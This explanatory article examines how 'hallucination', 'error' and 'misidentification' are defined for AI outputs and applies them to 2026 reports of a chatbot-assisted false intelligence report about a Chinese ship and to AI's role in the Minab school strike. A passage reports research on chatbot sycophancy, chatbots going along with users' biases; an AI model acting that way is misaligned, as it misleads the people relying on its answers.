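# Hallucination and Error in Reports of AI Failures, and What the Label Changes in Assessing Risk

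## What hallucination and error mean when said of AI

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. People mostly use the word for chatbots, which run on text-generating programs called large language models. Typical examples are a citation to a paper that does not exist, or a summary containing a figure that is not in the original document. Error is a broader term for any output that is wrong when judged against the facts, the source material or the task, whatever the cause. Journalists, engineers and investigators also write "mistake" or "misidentification", often about the same event. Researchers have never agreed on one definition of hallucination. Whether the choice of word matters when judging a risk depends first on what the word means and what kind of system produced the output.

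### How language models and classifiers produce output

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually a likely one and often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the text so far is "The ship is carrying steel", the model might give "tubes" 40 percent, "pipes" 25 percent and "coils" 10 percent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. These probabilities reflect patterns in the training text and whatever the user has supplied, such as a document to summarise. Nothing in this process checks the finished sentence against the ship's actual cargo. Many developers add a search or checking step around it, but the same process still produces both true and false sentences, and both can be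 fluent.

A classifier does a narrower job, choosing from a list of labels that its developers fix in advance, such as "pipe", "machine part" and "weapons component". It takes an input, often an image, computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. It can put a real thing in the wrong category, which is a misidentification, but it cannot make up a fourth label or add claims about where a shipment is going. A photograph of a crate of bicycles will still get one of the three labels unless the developers have added a "none of these" option.

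A language model can go wrong in many more ways than a classifier, including fabrication, which means producing content with no basis in any source. But the distinction between the two is a little blurred, because a language model can do a classifier's job. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained language models to label generated text as one of eleven types of hallucination, or as none. Their main model chose the right label for 83 percent of the test items. It sometimes failed the way a classifier does, by confusing similar labels, such as those for text that contradicts its input and text that contradicts itself.

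### How the word came into AI

An early use of the word was favourable. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) presented an algorithm to sharpen the tiny faces that surveillance cameras capture. It learned from sharp portraits how the fine detail of a face usually looks, and used this to build an image with 16 to 64 times as many pixels as the original. The additional pixels, they wrote, "are, in effect, hallucinated". The algorithm produced clear eyebrows and lips although the small image held little evidence of them. On photographs of other subjects, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than ordinary enlargement.

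In their 2000 paper, Baker and Kanade acknowledged that sharpening a blurred image adds no new information, but they expected a viewer to be much more confident about recognising someone from the sharpened image than from the blurred one. "Hallucination" therefore already meant detail that comes from the training examples rather than the case at hand. The output also already looked more trustworthy than the evidence behind it, which was a benefit for their purpose.

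In machine translation, hallucination meant a fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". They found such translations with a simple search, in many common designs of translation system. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, placed this output at an extreme end of the spectrum of translation failures, where a single mistranslated noun would hardly belong. They studied two forms that occur naturally: "detached" output, which has lost its connection to the source, and "oscillatory" output, which repeats itself.

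Within a few months, work on chatbots then used the word in two different senses. In May 2021, *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) examined systems that converse about a supplied text, such as a Wikipedia page, and often give fluent answers that the text does not justify. Answers were still judged against a document. In July, Facebook (now Meta) announced a chatbot that could search the internet. The announcement, Facebook AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), said that earlier models "infamously hallucinate knowledge", and explained that they "confidently state information that isn't correct". In this sense, a hallucination was a statement that was false about the world, and confidence had become part of the meaning.

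The company also reported that its new chatbot had cut hallucinations from 9.1 percent to 3.0 percent. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, the project's page on the company's platform for dialogue research, gives the same two numbers in a column headed "Factually Incorrect". Both labels describe the same measurement, but a reader of the announcement could easily suppose that it covered confident falsehoods in particular. The table gives no sign that it did.

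The general public took up the word "hallucination" after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before that date. In the press articles they collected, CNBC used the word for fabricated information that a model presents as factual, the New York Times for plausible answers that blur people, events and ideas, and CNN for making things up. A Forbes article instead used "AI hallucination" for people's unrealistic ideas about building machines with general intelligence.

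Maleki and her co-authors systematically reviewed how research papers define AI hallucination. They searched fourteen databases for work dated between January 2013 and October 1, 2023, so the review describes usage as it stood in ChatGPT's first year. Of the 3,753 records they found, they kept 333 that gave a definition or adopted one from another paper. No consistent definition emerged. Even within translation, one group had written "fluent but irrelevant" and another "fluent but inadequate", which describe different faults. Other authors preferred "confabulation", "delusion", "fabrication" or "factual errors". The count is incomplete because the reviewers had to cut about 17,000 Google Scholar results to 89 by searching for exact phrases. Still, Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, reached a similar result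 from 103 publications on language processing and a survey of 171 practitioners. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) still cites both findings as part of the state of the field.

### What the definitions require

Most definitions in use rely on one of three conditions, or a mixture: the output is unfaithful to a source, it is false about the world, or it is false and stated with confidence.

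The source definition is the oldest of these for text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the usual wording, which is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This suits translation and summarising, where there is always a document to compare with, but it does not consider whether the content is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

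Researchers who use the source definition commonly divide hallucinations into two kinds. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that nobody can verify from the source. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary in which the regulator rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds a price for the vaccine, when the article gives none, contains an extrinsic hallucination even if the price is correct. The meaning of "extrinsic" has since drifted, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses it for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. If extrinsic means inconsistent with reality, a correct price is not an extrinsic hallucination, even when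 the article doesn't give it.

The definition of hallucination as disagreement with the world spread once people began asking chatbots questions without giving them a document. Researchers now distinguish factuality, whether an output agrees with the world, from faithfulness, whether it agrees with the source material. Many recent definitions of hallucination include failures of either kind. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, for example, counts responses that are "seemingly plausible but factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected".

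The confidence definition adds a condition about manner. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, hallucinations are inaccurate statements made "with a highly confident tone" that fail to match the input or the real world. The survey then offers a formal version, in which a response $y$ is hallucinatory if

$$p_v(y \mid x_{\text{input}}, x_{\text{external}}, f) < \epsilon.$$

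Here $f$ is the model, $v$ is a check of the response against the input, outside knowledge, or both, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. A response counts as a hallucination when its probability of passing the check is too low. The formula has no term for tone, so it includes hedged falsehoods, which the sentence a few lines above it excludes.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination more strictly and exactly, as a confident incorrect response. A response counts as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. The paper gives two reasons for this definition. Current models are fluent by default, so requiring only that the output sound plausible excludes almost nothing. An unhedged falsehood is also more dangerous than a hedged one, because it gives the reader no cue to check it. These are good reasons, but the definition is a proposal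 for how to use the word rather than a description of how people use it. In the paper's own audit, only 35 percent of recent hallucination papers defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

### One manifest under each definition

In an invented case, a ship's manifest lists "steel tubes", and nobody has opened the crates. A user gives the manifest to a chatbot and asks what the ship is carrying. The chatbot reports "centrifuge tubes", meaning parts for the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

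By the source definition, the chatbot's claim about centrifuge tubes is a hallucination whatever the crates contain, because the manifest supports "steel" and "tubes" but not "centrifuge". The hallucination is extrinsic because some centrifuge tubes are made of steel, so the manifest neither confirms nor rules out the claim. If the chatbot had written "the manifest lists centrifuge tubes", the hallucination would be intrinsic, because the manifest contradicts that claim about what it lists.

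On the world definition, no one can tell whether the chatbot hallucinated until the inspectors report what they found. It hallucinated if they find water pipe but not if they find centrifuge tubes, even though it had equally little to go on in both cases. This should worry anyone who plans to use the chatbot on the next manifest, because a lucky guess would be recorded as a success.

Under the confidence definition, the chatbot hallucinated only if the crates held water pipe and it stated flatly that they held centrifuge tubes. If the output was "possibly centrifuge tubes, but this is uncertain", Kim and colleagues would class it as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. An officer who reads "possibly centrifuge tubes" may still raise the alarm.

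If the chatbot had been translating the manifest from another language, the classification would change again under the 2018 usage. The error would be an ordinary mistranslation, because only one word is wrong and the output is still about tubes on a ship, which makes it far from untethered.

Liu and colleagues try to fit such verdicts into one scheme. Anyone who alleges a hallucination must first specify a reference world (what counts as true for the task), a view (which part of it was available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). They must then split the output into separate claims and mark each as true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. With the manifest as the reference, and no rule that the manifest is complete, "the tubes are for centrifuges" is unknown, so there is no hallucination.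 With the inspectors' findings as the reference, and a policy that they override the manifest, the same claim is false if the crates hold water pipe. The scheme excludes a vague hedge such as "likely" unless it is made testable, as in "70% likely". Liu and colleagues concede that the conflict policy can be a matter of judgement when sources disagree, but the scheme requires that judgement to be stated, so others can dispute it.

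| Definition | Water pipe; chatbot states "centrifuge tubes" flatly | Water pipe; chatbot writes "possibly centrifuge tubes" | Centrifuge tubes after all; chatbot states it flatly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to the source | Yes | Arguably yes | Yes |
| False about the world | Yes | Unclear | No |
| False and stated with confidence | Yes | No | No |
| False against a named reference, here the inspection (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Outside the scheme | No |

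The definitions agree only in the case where the crates hold water pipe and the chatbot flatly states otherwise.

### What separates hallucination from other errors

Every "yes" in the table is also an error, if departing from the source counts as an error. If only factual mistakes count, there is one exception, the chatbot that departed from the manifest but was right about the centrifuge tubes by luck. Apart from that case, hallucination is a kind of error under all these definitions, which differ on which errors count as hallucinations.

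Liu and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for errors caused by a model's wrong internal picture of the world. They exclude planning errors, where the picture is right but the action is poor, as when a system reads "steel tubes" correctly and then sends its report to the wrong office. They also exclude cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but training or prompting has pushed it towards confident answers anyway. This last exclusion is hard to reconcile with their formal definition, which counts any false claim in the output as a hallucination, whatever its cause. An investigator who has only the output cannot tell whether the words "centrifuge tubes" came from a wrong internal picture or from a push towards confident answers, and so cannot apply a distinction based on cause.

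Xu and colleagues define hallucination very broadly. Their eleven types include output that has the wrong length or format and output that omits required details. They would call it a hallucination if the chatbot had left the tubes off its list. Under a definition this broad, "hallucination" means little more than "error". By contrast, van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) discusses hallucination and omission as separate faults in systems that turn data into text.

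Classifiers are an awkward case. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of the open crate "weapons component" when the crate holds water pipe. The label would count as a hallucination under a definition that requires only that the output be false about the world. There is some precedent for this usage: Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta note that vision researchers have used "hallucination" for systems that detect objects that are not there. But the crate did contain tubes, and the classifier put them in the wrong category, so "misidentification" is more exact. That word also describes the chatbot's output fairly well, since the chatbot too started from real tubes and ended with the wrong kind. A report that uses either word for this cargo leaves open whether the system was generating sentences from a document or choosing a label for a picture.

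## The Chinese ship report of 2026 and the names it was given

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with a false warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of a chatbot. US forces were getting ready to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report and stopped the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

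Most of the coverage since then retells that article, so a dozen matching headlines are still one piece of evidence. Some outlets called the failure an "error" or "mistake", while others used "hallucination", "fabricated" or "fake". They variously blamed the chatbot, the analyst and the Pentagon.

### From the manifest to the aircraft

The fullest retelling is Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, on the shipping news site gCaptain. In this account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, a military headquarters in Hawaii, queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined publicly available information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme.

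The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. According to the public account, the false claim came from the first use of AI, and the second only changed its appearance. But reformatting can also change what a text claims. If the chatbot first answered "possibly nuclear-related" and the finished report omitted "possibly", its readers could not have known about the doubt. Schuler's account contains no evidence either way.

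Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), a post on a technology news forum, reproduces the paragraphs in which CNN described what happened next. They also give the number of sources for most points:

- Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship.
- Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it.
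- One of those two, and one other person, said that military planes were in the air.
- One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

CNN does not say how many sources described the discovery that ended the operation. Just before the planned boarding, officials "dug deeper" into the report, learned that the analyst had used AI, and found that the chatbot had "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying". Schuler reports details of the query, including the mixing of open and classified material, but also does not say how many people described them. An investigator would need those details to decide what kind of failure this was. It would also help to know why the officials looked again, because a routine check is a much better safeguard than one person's lucky suspicion, but neither Schuler nor the CNN paragraphs on Slashdot give a reason.

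Some of these facts changed in the retelling. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the planes were in the air "according to the two other sources", which wrongly implies that no source described both the boarding party and the aircraft. It also says that a special operations analyst found out that the report was AI-generated. In CNN's account, the analyst wrote the report and passed it on, and other officials discovered that it was AI-generated.

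### What is not public

The largest gap is the cargo, which CNN could not identify. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. Without knowing the cargo, we can't be sure what the officials discovered. They may have learned what was on board, which would show that the claim was false. Or they may have found only that the evidence did not support the claim, in which case it was baseless but nobody had checked it against the cargo. "Entirely false" suggests that they knew what was on board, but the phrase comes from one anonymous person and can't be literally true of a report about a ship that existed.

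The manifest is not public either, and it is unclear whether the chatbot had it. Schuler writes of intelligence "related to the vessel's manifest", which could be a summary or an intercepted message about it. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) has a simpler version, in which the analyst asked the chatbot to analyse the manifest. If the chatbot only had someone's summary, comparing its answer with the manifest would be unfair, because the mistake could already have been in the summary.

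The public has not seen the analyst's prompt either. The analyst may have asked "What is this ship carrying?" or "Could any of this cargo be used in a nuclear weapons programme?" A correct "yes" to the second question could become a false report if someone later dropped the word "could". If the analyst asked a leading question like the second, the analyst contributed more to the failure and the chatbot less.

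The tool is also unidentified. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reported that it was not known whether the chatbot was commercially available or a US government product. The use of classified intelligence suggests that the tool was approved for such material, but the analyst could have pasted secret text into an unapproved one. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* opens by saying that AI produces false results from time to time, "particularly when using older, lower-end chatbots". Readers may infer that the analyst used such a chatbot, but there is no public evidence for that.

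### Official responses

CNN asked Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon for comment and got no reply, according to Schuler. The Straits Times reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. A Defense Department official told Europa Press on the day the story appeared that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats around the world every day. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, but affirmed the department's commitment to "rigorous verification" of all intelligence and to the responsible use of new technologies.

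This statement neither confirms nor denies CNN's account. If the account is right, verification stopped the boarding, but only after the report had gone out and aircraft had taken off. President Trump announced the same day that he was barring journalists from CNN and two other outlets from the White House over what he called fake news. Europa Press noted that he did not say whether the ban was related to the ship story, so his announcement is not a denial either. China had not commented at that point.

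The word "hallucination" entered the official record through a letter from three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), an Indian news agency report dated September 22, covers the letter. The senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. They described the ship case as an aborted operation "driven by potential AI-hallucination in disseminated intelligence". They relied on public reports, and IANS noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures.

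In their letter, the senators also cited a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. They named a fault in the input for Minab and a type of output for the ship, but both descriptions could easily fit the same kind of event. A system that works from an old map may state something false about what stands at a location today, which is a hallucination if the word covers every false statement by an AI system. The false claim about the ship may have come from bad intelligence that the chatbot repeated. An inspector who took the letter's wording as a diagnosis would examine only the data for Minab and only the model for the ship, although both should be examined in each case.

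### What the outlets called it

Several outlets used the broadest terms. Schuler's headline and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) both use "AI error", while the Maritime Executive chose "AI mistake". On October 8 the Argentine outlet Perfil ran *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026). Its full headline attributes the near-boarding to an AI "alucinación", or hallucination, but the summary beneath it calls the same thing an "error".

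Others wrote as though the chatbot had made the story up. Raw Story's headline describes a chatbot "inventing" a nuclear smuggling threat, though its opening sentence calls the claim a "bad guess", which is milder because a guess can start from real evidence. Barrientos's *One AI Claim About a Chinese Ship*, on Gadget Review, uses the neutral word "claim" in its headline, but its summary says the chatbot "fabricated" the report. Slashdot used "Fake AI Intelligence" in its headline but called the report "inaccurate" in the text.

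A third group of headlines made the technology, or the policy behind it, the subject of the sentence. The technology site Engadget published *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026). The Daily Beast published *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026), where "Pentagon Pete" is Hegseth.

Some outlets changed what the phrase "almost started a war" referred to, so readers would come away with different ideas of what the source had blamed. In CNN's story, the source said it about the report. In Schuler's article, the source says it about the whole episode, and Raw Story's headline applies it to the chatbot. The Daily Beast's summary applies it to "the Defense Department's AI frenzy" and attributes it to "insiders", although CNN attributed it to one person.

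The table gives each outlet's headline wording and the subject of the sentence that assigns the mistake. Where there is no such sentence, it gives the nearest equivalent in the headline or summary.

| Source | Wording in the headline | Who or what made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lillis and Cohen, CNN | "false intelligence report" | "a chatbot the analyst had used" |
| Schuler, gCaptain | "AI error" | an AI chatbot used by an analyst |
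| Ynet | "AI error" | an "AI-assisted intelligence report" |
| The Maritime Executive | "AI mistake" | AI, in the headline |
| Perfil | "alucinación" (hallucination) | AI, in the headline; nobody in the summary |
| The Straits Times | "flawed AI-linked intel" | an AI chatbot in the article; "an analyst" in the summary |
| Europa Press | "informe erróneo de IA" (erroneous AI report) | AI and a chatbot |
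| The Jerusalem Post | "AI-generated intelligence report" | "a chatbot used by the analyst" |
| Slashdot | "fake AI intelligence" | the chatbot, in CNN's words |
| Raw Story | a chatbot "inventing" a threat | "a chatbot's bad guess" |
| Barrientos, Gadget Review | "AI claim" | "an AI chatbot" |
| Campbell, Engadget | "AI" | AI, in the headline |
| Ornedo, The Daily Beast | "AI strategy" | the Defense Department's "AI frenzy" |

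In most rows the wording attributes the fault to the chatbot or to AI in general, and mentions the analyst, if at all, as the person who used the tool. The Straits Times is the exception. It ran an article from the news agency AFP in which the chatbot "had misidentified the material", under a summary in which the analyst had "mistakenly identified" it.

### Which names the facts support

"Error" and "mistake" are accurate if CNN's sources are right, because they mean only that the output was wrong. "Misidentification" is equally well supported and more informative. It matches CNN's wording, in which the ship was carrying some material and the chatbot was wrong about what the material was. The term does not explain why the chatbot was wrong.

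"Hallucination" is harder to justify. The claim about the cargo is a hallucination under the world definition if the officials knew what was on board. Under the source definition, nobody can tell without seeing the intelligence that the chatbot used. Under the confidence definition, it depends on how the chatbot worded its first answer, which can't be determined from the finished report because the analyst and a second use of AI came in between. Perfil's headline leaves out this uncertainty, which the senators acknowledged by writing "potential AI-hallucination".

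Three invented versions of the event show how much is still unknown. In each, the ship is carrying ordinary industrial pumps, and the chatbot answers that they are for a nuclear weapons programme.

In the first version, the manifest lists pumps and the other intelligence contains no reference to anything nuclear. The chatbot added the nuclear link itself, so the claim is both false and a hallucination by the source definition. "Fabricated" would be a fair word for that link.

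In the second case, the intelligence includes an intercepted call in which a trader lies about the pumps to impress a buyer, and the chatbot repeats the lie. Its answer is an error even though it matches the source. Replacing the chatbot would not help much, because a human analyst who trusted the call would have written the same thing.

In the third version, a genuine message about nuclear components concerns another ship with a similar name, and the chatbot attaches it to the wrong manifest. The conclusion is false even though every source is accurate. This version deserves some attention because the combination of different sources is one of the few technical details in CNN's account. But it is just a possibility, and only the query records could show which version, if any, is close to the truth.

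"AI error" would be an acceptable headline for all three, so it is safe but not very useful. "Fabricated" and "inventing" fit only the first. CNN's account does not support that version over the others, so Barrientos and Raw Story claimed more than the facts allow. Barrientos also attributed the whole report to the chatbot, when the analyst had asked the question and then used AI to format the answer. For the same reason, Ynet's term "AI-assisted" is better than "AI-generated". CNN's phrase was "generated with the help of AI". "Fake" is the least suitable because it suggests that somebody meant to deceive, and nothing in CNN's account indicates that.

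The Straits Times' summary names only the analyst and, as an account of what happened, contradicts the article beneath it. It is easier to defend as a statement of responsibility, because the analyst chose to rely on the chatbot's answer and make it into a report. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's own principles for AI hold personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgement over its use. A sentence such as "an analyst relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo" would give both the cause and the responsibility, and would be barely longer.

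Ornedo's headline presents a policy as the established cause of the incident, but the policy is only a plausible contributing cause. In January, a few months before the incident, Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. The memo announcing it, which the Jerusalem Post quotes via CNN, promised all three million of the department's civilian and military staff direct access to leading AI models. CNN also reported, according to Schuler, that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. These conditions make such a failure more likely, but there is no public evidence that the analyst got the chatbot through the strategy or would have worked differently without it.

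The outlets also differed over what nearly happened. CNN described preparations to intercept and board a ship. Ynet wrote in its headline that the United States nearly seized it, and Engadget wrote in its summary that the US "nearly attacked" it. Boarding a ship to inspect its cargo is serious, but it need not involve seizing the vessel or firing on it. A war would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and neither side to back down. CNN wrote that a US move against a Chinese ship "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". That is a reasonable concern, and one of CNN's sources put the danger more strongly, but neither the outlet nor the source gave a probability. The choice between "board" and "attack" matters more for judging how dangerous the episode was than the choice between "error" and "hallucination".

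## Finding where the false statement came from

Someone who knows only that a report was false can't tell where the false statement began. All three invented versions of the ship case could have produced the same report. To tell such cases apart, an investigator has to trace the statement from the original record to the final text and check each step.

### Seven questions and the evidence they need

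The table lists the questions in the order information usually travels. All the examples are invented, and in each one a report wrongly states that a ship is carrying centrifuge tubes.

| Question | Evidence needed | Example of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Was the source record wrong or out of date? | The record as it stood that day, and an independent check such as an inspection | A clerk typed "centrifuge tubes" on the manifest of a ship carrying water pipe |
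| Did the system receive the right record? | The log of files and search results that went into the model | The search returned the manifest of another ship with a similar name |
| Did it misread a passage that was there? | The passage and the output, side by side | The manifest lists "tubes for centrifugal pumps" |
| Did it draw a conclusion that the passages do not support? | Everything the system received, and a reader who knows the subject | The manifest lists "steel tubes", and the chatbot guessed their use from the buyer's name |
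| Did it invent a source or a fact? | A search for the source in the files, catalogues and official registers | The chatbot cited an export licence that no authority had issued |
| Did the wording of the question invite the answer? | The whole conversation | The user asked, "Which centrifuge parts is this ship carrying?" |
| Did a person change or overstate the output? | The raw output and every later draft | The chatbot wrote "possibly centrifuge tubes" and the analyst deleted "possibly" |

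It makes sense to check the record first. If the manifest says "centrifuge tubes", a chatbot that copies it perfectly will still produce a false report, and weeks of testing the chatbot will not reveal the cause. Finding one fault is no reason to skip the remaining questions, because the clerk's typing error does not rule out a leading question from the user or a careless edit by the analyst afterwards.

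Much of this evidence disappears quickly. Someone may correct the source record the day after the incident, so the investigator needs a copy of the version the system used. The log should include the documents the system received, the version of the model, and any standing instructions the developer or employer placed ahead of the user's words. Users often never see those instructions. Asking the same question again is a poor substitute for the log, because the model picks its words with some randomness and the developer may have updated it since.

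Misreading, unsupported conclusions and invention are hard to tell apart. If the manifest lists "tubes for centrifugal pumps", the word "centrifuge" is probably a misreading of that phrase. If the manifest lists only "steel tubes" but the chatbot also received a document about uranium enrichment, it probably combined the two into an unsupported conclusion. If nothing it received resembles the claim, invention is more likely, though the chatbot could also be repeating something from its training text. The investigator can't settle this by asking the chatbot why it wrote "centrifuge", because it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, and the explanation may be plausible without describing what happened.

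A leading question can produce a false answer even when the chatbot has the right document. "Which centrifuge parts is this ship carrying?" presupposes that there are some, and a chatbot may list parts instead of objecting. Defense One (2026) reported on a Princeton paper in which researchers found that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with their users, gives people false confidence and isolates them within their existing biases. An analyst who already suspects a ship could therefore become more confident without learning anything. But this finding is about the effect on users, so it can't show that a particular question produced a particular false answer.

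When someone uses AI twice, as the analyst did in the ship case, the first output becomes the source record for the second use, and the investigator has to go through the questions again.

### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to the Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

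The official findings are not public. An investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, but its results were still unreleased in July, when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded them on July 13. In September, Chinese state television's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (CCTV, 2026) noted that the US had still not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known therefore comes from officials who talked to American reporters, and some of it is available only through other outlets' summaries.

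On those accounts, the source record was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes how that happened. The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and it later became a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

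Old satellite pictures are the other commonly cited fault, but their age may matter less than it seems. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. CCTV reported that commercial pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. If both reports are right, the military's imagery may have been recent enough to show a school, and someone may have misread it or not looked closely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, gives this some support by reporting that officials missed "subtle changes" in satellite imagery. But he also writes that reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared current pictures with older ones. To check this, an investigator would need the exact image the reviewers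 saw.

The role of AI is harder to establish, though there is good evidence that the military used it in the campaign. *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, from CBS News, cites two sources who confirmed that the attack on Iran involved Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how. Several sources told CNN's Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that tools like Claude sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that military staff use to plan strikes. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

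None of these reports establishes that the school was among those suggestions. Albergotti's sources thought that the compound had probably come from a target list that people had compiled over decades, because the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But they were describing the usual practice and may not have seen the records of this strike. If Maven did suggest the building, it could have repeated the classification in the official database. Its output would then have been wrong because the record was wrong.

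The September reports describe a different kind of AI-related fault. In an account relayed by CCTV, officials said some staff at US Central Command, which directed the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about targets. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that the company did not consider its job. This could happen without Maven producing any false statements, so an investigator who searched its output for one could miss the problem.

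It is also unclear how carefully people checked the target. Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, but a further process for testing the accuracy of the underlying intelligence is optional, and The Decoder could not say whether anyone had started it. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) claimed, crediting CNN, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in that version, so the claim needs checking against CNN's report. If it is true, some people overrode a warning while others waited for one that never came, which is possible because they may have been using different systems.

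Early stories tended to blame either AI or people. On March 18, Albergotti described an "immediate rush to blame AI" and blamed humans instead in his headline. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have found the school. That may be true of a system set up to run such a search, but there is no evidence that Maven was running one.

Six days later, AI was back in a Military Times headline, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The article also repeats what sources had told CNN about the preliminary findings, which were that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Ukrainian drone operators told Military Times that they recognised the likely cause at once, but they were judging from their own experience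 with semi-autonomous weapons.

The September headlines were no more precise. Erfan wrote "Pentagon Blames AI" in the headline, but the article also lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also has AI in its headline, although its summary describes the basic problem as a military record that had not been updated to reflect changes at the site. The headline of the CCTV report translates as "Pentagon investigators: a series of US mistakes led to the attack on an Iranian school". It fits the evidence better than the others because it allows for more than one fault.

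### The Deloitte report

Unlike the building in Minab, which existed but was wrongly recorded, some of the sources in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025 had never existed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations agreed to pay 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, on penalties in the welfare system, and published it in July. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then found up to 20 errors in it, according to *When AI «hallucinates»*, an article from the Spanish engineering school ETSII UPM.

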